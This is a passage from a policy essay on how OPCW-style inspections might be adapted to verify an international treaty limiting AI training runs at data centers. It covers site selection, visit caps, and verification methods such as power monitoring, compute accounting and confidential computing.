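| Time since the last visit, up to ten years | The same, up to about two years | Well |

Each additional chemical plant widens the range of chemistry a site can do. But a single cluster can already run any kind of software, so additional clusters only give inspectors more places to look.

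Capacity matters more, but only up to a size that depends on the treaty's limit on operations. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100-equivalents can do 10^24 operations in 28 hours, so a site ten times as large would save a violator only about a day. If the limit were 10^27 operations, the smaller site would need more than three years and the larger one about four months, so size would be one of the best guides to which sites are relevant.

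The activity code should carry little weight in choosing which data centers to inspect. A pesticide maker can't easily pass for a soap maker, but a data center's code describes only the software it ran last year. Giving "training" a high weight would also send inspectors mainly to the companies that declare it.

Fast links between accelerators are a better sign. Accelerators that train one model together by the usual method must exchange results constantly, so the owner has to buy switches and cables that inspectors can see. Like a PSF plant, these links indicate capability, not just past use, although newer methods of training across distant sites make them less reliable.

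Ten years is too long to take a data center's last inspection into account. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is about a fivefold increase in two years. A site inspected two years ago may now have entirely different equipment.

### Why the largest site may not come first

An invented score shows how these choices work out:

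Score = √N × M × G × F × A

- N is the number of clusters with at least 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 if there are none.
- M is 3 if the site has 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and 1 otherwise.
- G is 3 if the site trains general-purpose models or its use is unknown, and 1 otherwise.
- F is 7 if fast links join at least 10,000 H100-equivalents in one cluster, and 1 otherwise.
- A is the number of years since the last visit divided by two, up to a maximum of 1.

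The table applies it to four hypothetical sites that inspectors have never visited.

| Site | √N | M | G | F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental company: four fast clusters of 12,000 H100-equivalents each, use unknown | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 126 |
| AI developer: one training cluster of 300,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 63 |
| Campus that only answers users' queries: 500,000, linked in small groups | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
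| Weather service: one cluster of 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rental company has less than a tenth of the query campus's capacity but 42 times its score. The higher score is reasonable if the treaty forbids runs that 12,000 accelerators could finish in a day or two, because many customers use the site and few outsiders know what they do there. The developer's cluster is larger, but satellites, reporters and local officials probably watch it already.

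The query campus's score of 3 is less reassuring, because the campus could become the most capable site on the list if its owner bought faster links. An inspectorate would need to know about such upgrades, and it should keep some visits for low-scoring sites, as the OPCW does. The weights are also guesses. The OPCW re-sorted its product groups after years of inspections. A new inspectorate would lack that experience, so it might start by giving sites nearly equal odds of inspection and adjust them later.

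### A cap of 20 visits

A data center treaty might borrow the OPCW's cap on yearly visits to each country, which is three plus 5 percent of the country's sites, up to a total of 20. Large data centers are concentrated in far fewer countries than chemical plants. In late November 2026, Epoch AI tracked 99 AI data centers with 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa together had 37 of the sites. The five largest sites, all in the United States, had 28 percent of the total power.

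Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (plausible range 30 to 79 percent) and notes that most of the sites are American. The list therefore overstates the American share, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States and China far ahead of everyone else in AI development.

For the 37 sites in those five states, the percentage rule would allow four or five visits a year, or about one every eight years for an average site. With a flat limit of 20 visits a year, an average site could be visited about every two years. If the threshold were lowered to 10 megawatts and half of Koopmanschap and Barten's 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size were in the United States, the percentage rule would allow between 11 and 20 visits a year. An average site's chance of a visit in a given year would be about 7 percent at the low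 end of that range of data centers and 3 percent at the high end.

The cap would also send the remaining inspections to the wrong places. If an inspectorate could make 100 visits a year and two countries held nearly all the large sites, the cap would allow at most 40 visits to those two, and the other 60 would go to smaller sites elsewhere. The OPCW already has a mild version of this problem.

Under the Schedule 2 rules, inspectors must visit every large site regularly, without a draw. A data center treaty could require the same for sites above some high threshold and keep the draw and the cap for those below it. Visiting each of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's data once a year would take about half as many inspections as the OPCW carried out in industry in 2024 and would cover nearly half of the world's AI computing capacity.

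Governments might still refuse. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) opens with the test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither country based its number on seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. The United States and China would receive most of the inspections under an AI treaty, so they would have the most reason to bargain the number down.

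### What a short visit could settle

The case for copying the 24-hour OCPF inspection at data centers rests on four premises:

1. Inspectors can tell the declared equipment apart from everything else.
2. Changing what the equipment does takes time and leaves signs.
3. Forbidden activity leaves evidence behind.
4. The operator can shield its secrets without defeating the inspection.

How much each premise matters depends on what the operator is hiding. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes undeclared uses of declared clusters, undeclared clusters inside known data centers, and undeclared clusters that stand alone. All three cases have chemical counterparts.

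| What the operator hides | Chemical counterpart | What a 24-hour visit could find |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared use of a declared cluster | Making sarin in a declared reactor | Little, unless instruments were recording beforehand |
| Undeclared cluster in a known data center | A locked building that the briefing left out | A good deal, because a cluster needs space, power and cooling |
| Undeclared cluster somewhere else | A factory that the country never listed | Nothing |

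### Telling the equipment apart

Accelerators are at least as easy to recognize as chemical reactors. They have model and serial numbers, and they use much more power than ordinary servers. Epoch AI can usually identify an AI data center in satellite images by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and substation. This method can miss Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. An inspector inside the building could still identify the chips.

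The comparison with chemical plants is much weaker for what the equipment does. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, 2026) points out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster trains medical models and cyberweapons. But a cluster is equipment, like a reactor, and a reactor can also make both medicines and poisons. A forbidden model is a better counterpart of sarin, and is harder to recognize. A portable instrument can identify sarin, but a model is a file of numbers, and finding out what it can do takes many tests, which may miss something.

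A limit on the number of operations in a training run avoids this difficulty because inspectors would only have to measure the run. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a rule of this kind may not fully capture a goal like preventing harmful capabilities.

A mixed site also runs non-AI work, such as weather forecasting. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to check it. The operator could move the work to ordinary processors, or inspectors could classify it by its code or by how its data moves between chips. If the work isn't sensitive, the operator could show it to the inspectors. A weather service would probably do that, but a drug company simulating new molecules would not.

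### Switching in seconds

To switch a reactor from insecticide to a nerve agent, a company has to empty and clean it, bring in different raw materials and perhaps add ventilation. Even a well-prepared cheat needs hours or days, and the purchases leave records. Switching an accelerator to a forbidden use requires only different software. After an OPCW-style notice, the operator of a forbidden training run could save the model's current state, run ordinary jobs during the visit and resume the run after the inspectors left. With 120 hours' notice, the operator could keep training until the last hour and lose little more than a day of training.

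Shorter notice would barely help, because the operator could make the switch while the inspectors were at the gate. The premise therefore does not hold for accelerators as they normally work.

An operator that declares a hall for answering queries could accept a physical limit on how fast groups of accelerators exchange data. Converting the hall to large-scale training would then require new cables and switches, which take time to install and which inspectors can see. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include limits of this type. A tight limit would slow down lawful work, because the largest models need many chips to answer even one query, while a loose limit would leave room for training methods that use very little bandwidth.

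A cluster can switch to a forbidden job instantly, but finishing the job takes much longer. A run of 10^24 operations takes 12 days on 1,000 H100-equivalents, and a run at the frontier of AI takes thousands of chips for months. Continuous monitoring would leave plenty of time to notice such a run, but an inspector who visits one day a year would need luck or a record of the other 364 days.

### What a forbidden run leaves behind

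Sampling can detect what a chemical process leaves behind, as it did at Syria's Barzah site, but a forbidden training run leaves nothing on the chips once the operator clears their memory. The operator can also take the finished model out of the building on a disk. The evidence is electricity use, data traffic, files and people's memories, and inspectors will miss most of it unless it is recorded at the time.

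The simplest record is the operator's own log of which jobs ran, for whom and on which chips. Cloud companies keep logs for billing. But a company that hides a training run would also edit the log, so inspectors need some records that the operator can't change.

Electricity use is a promising signal of what a data center is computing. Accelerators that train a model in step tend to compute and then pause to exchange results at the same time, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a passive meter outside the chips detected such training hidden in a workload declared as answering queries. Only varying the amount of real work in each step weakened the detector. A determined cheat could do that, though it would probably slow the training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes finer measurements, recording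 the current that an Nvidia H200 draws during training, query answering, work unrelated to AI, and bursts of training concealed in declared query answering. Results from one model of chip may not transfer to a hall with several generations of hardware.

Inspectors could also compare the total computing a site did with the total it declared, a method called compute accounting. Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares jobs that add up to 10^25 operations. If its software reached half of the chips' top speed, the declared jobs took about 2.8 million chip-hours. The other 4.4 million are unexplained and could have done another 1.6 × 10^25 operations, 16 times the Scher draft's limit on training. If the software reached only a fifth of top speed, the declared jobs took 7.0 million chip-hours, which leaves only 0.2 million unexplained.

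Inspectors would need to tell whether an operator's software is slow or the operator is hiding work. Baker and colleagues report that software uses anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of a chip's top speed. They suggest assuming that software runs efficiently and helping slow but honest operators to improve, perhaps with payment. Inspectors could also check whether the data center's pattern of power use fits the declared job. Chemical inspectors have an easier task when they compare a Schedule 2 plant's purchases with its output, because chemistry limits how much product a tonne of raw material can yield.

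Accounting works only if the declared jobs really happened. To check that, inspectors could have a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides guard, repeat random pieces of the declared work and compare the results. If 1 percent of the pieces were false, repeating 300 of them would turn up at least one with a probability of about 95 percent. The method has two weak points:

- **Exact repetition.** The same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Baker and colleagues suggest fixing the random choices and using whole-number arithmetic. A cheat might also invent results that pass the comparison, which would call for further tests.
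- **Stored data.** The operator has to keep its inputs until someone checks them. Storage would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of processing the data, but some AI companies let customers choose to have nothing kept.

Traffic could provide another record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint, or hash, of everything that enters or leaves a data center through its outside connection. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes. The operator would later have to show declared jobs that match the recorded traffic. The fingerprints would not reveal a model that someone carried out on a disk, so inspectors would also have to control what people carry in and out.

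All of these methods need instruments inside the data center, where the operator might tamper with them. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple, open design and take apart a random sample of the devices. The devices would stay offline, and inspectors would read them on site while the owner watched, as they do with some nuclear equipment. Someone would also have to look for hidden power cables and generators that bypass the meters.

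In a 24-hour visit, inspectors could sensibly count chips, check seals and trace cables, and rely on instruments to detect forbidden runs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a similar division of labor after studying 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In their data, international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other directly. The researchers also want an unusual reading to trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another.

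Inspectors could be hard to find. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that OPCW and nuclear inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. Counting chips takes less expertise than judging a training log, so using instruments would ease the problem at the site, though someone would still have to interpret the readings.

### Shielding the secrets

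Even without managed access, walking through a data center probably reveals less than walking through a specialty chemical plant, because rows of servers look much alike. But to learn what the servers do, inspectors would have to examine the model, its code and the customers' data, which are confidential. These are also easier to steal than a chemical process, because a copied model works immediately, while a rival who learns a reactor's temperature still has to develop the rest of the process.

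Confidential computing, which Nvidia builds into its Hopper and Blackwell chips, addresses part of the problem of keeping data private during inspections. The chip keeps data encrypted and decrypts it only for a program that both sides have read and approved. The program runs its test and releases only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already shown that organizations can test private data in this way without revealing it to each other.

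Harack considers the feature good enough to start with for commercial models, but he would not rely on it against a serious attempt by the United States or China to break it. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related features. A flaw in a chip's hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture.

For the most sensitive work, Harack describes a stronger arrangement that nobody has built. The operator's hardware would record a cryptographic fingerprint of each job as it ran. The operator would later bring the data to a neutral data center that both sides guard. Computers there would confirm that the data match the fingerprints, run the agreed tests and release only the results. The tests could stay secret too, so the operator couldn't prepare a model just to pass them.

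Daley is less sure that technology can provide the evidence without revealing secrets. Even a series of bare confirmations could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store them and analyze them years later with better AI. A government that fears this will release less. The other side then becomes less certain and asks for more, which increases the first government's fear. Daley would let the inspected country verify what each monitoring channel collected, kept and passed on, but he says that whether this could work against a hostile state is conjecture.

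The table sets out which of the methods are available.

| Method | What it could establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's logs | Which jobs ran, and for whom | In use, but the operator can edit them |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | What staff know and the declaration leaves out | Common in other fields |
| Power measurement | Whether training is hidden in other work | Tested in research |
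| Confidential computing | Whether private data pass an agreed test | On sale, but uncertain against powerful states |
| Job records signed by the chips | Which code and data produced a model | A limited version exists |
| Re-running sampled work | Whether declared jobs happened as described | Research methods, without the trusted clusters |
| Network limits | Whether conversion would take time | Proposal |
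| Fingerprints of outside traffic | Whether data match a declared job | Proposal |
| Neutral data center | The same as confidential computing, with stronger protection | Proposal |

The personnel methods need the least preparation. At a chemical plant, a government official sits in on interviews, which discourages confessions. Baker and colleagues propose that staff regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, so that a whistleblower's visit would look like everyone else's. Large AI projects involve hundreds of people, any of whom could report a violation, though a government could choose loyal staff for a forbidden project.

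The 2025 reports are cautiously optimistic about the technical methods. Baker and colleagues expect that most of them could be circumvented until they are researched and tested further. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that governments could not verify rules on data center computations today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort, even if companies train large models across many small sites and militaries use AI for secret work. Both reports assume that governments will pay for the research and let the equipment into their data centers. Persuading them to do so may be harder than the engineering.

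### Where chemistry and computing fall

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe argue that whether governments manage to control a technology depends on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily one country can tell another's military use of the technology from its civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use it. A treaty needs closer monitoring if military and civilian uses look alike, but if the technology is also widely used, that monitoring exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe expect this combination to create a "dead zone" in which governments reject almost every option.

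One study classified 24 weapon technologies over 29 periods. Five cases fell in the "dead zone": cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space systems since 1970 and biological weapons since 1953. Only biological weapons led to an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

Chemical weapons escaped the dead zone because armies use them for only a few purposes, even though their production is hard to distinguish from ordinary industry. An inspector at a pesticide plant therefore learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. Because chemistry has so many civilian uses, inspections worried companies more than generals, and the negotiators responded by protecting trade secrets.

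| Property | Chemical plants | Clusters of accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of forbidden use in the equipment | Some, such as filtered air | Almost none |
| Time to convert | Hours to months | Seconds or minutes |
| Military use of the technology | Narrow | Broad and growing |
| Civilian use of the technology | Very broad | Very broad |

Based on these properties, computing belongs in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe left out components that are not weapons in themselves, such as microprocessors, so they did not classify computing. But they predict that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and governments will not show each other the code.

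Their forecast concerns limits on military AI, however, and a treaty could use a different criterion. If countries had to declare every training run above a certain size, inspectors would need to tell large runs from small ones, not military models from civilian ones, and large runs take thousands of chips and a great deal of power. Daley places such clusters between missile silos, which are easy to see and count, and biotechnology, where a fermenter could be making beer or a weapon. But the integration problem would remain, because a meter that detects a large training run may also pick up an intelligence agency's work in the same hall.

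The evidence for the dead zone is also thin, since there are only five cases. The lack of a treaty on motor vehicles may just mean that nobody badly wanted one. Vaynman and Volpe themselves treat technology as one of several influences, alongside politics and the balance of power.

One of the paper's cases shows that a technology can change zones. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, largely because Soviet military and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the military missiles stood in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American officials could tell them apart without inspections, and agreements followed.

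Governments could make computing easier to inspect in a similar way. They could limit the network speed in halls that only answer queries, and keep military work out of commercial data centers so that foreign inspectors there would learn less about the armed forces. But the military work would then move to military data centers, and any that were closed to inspectors would be the obvious place for a forbidden run.
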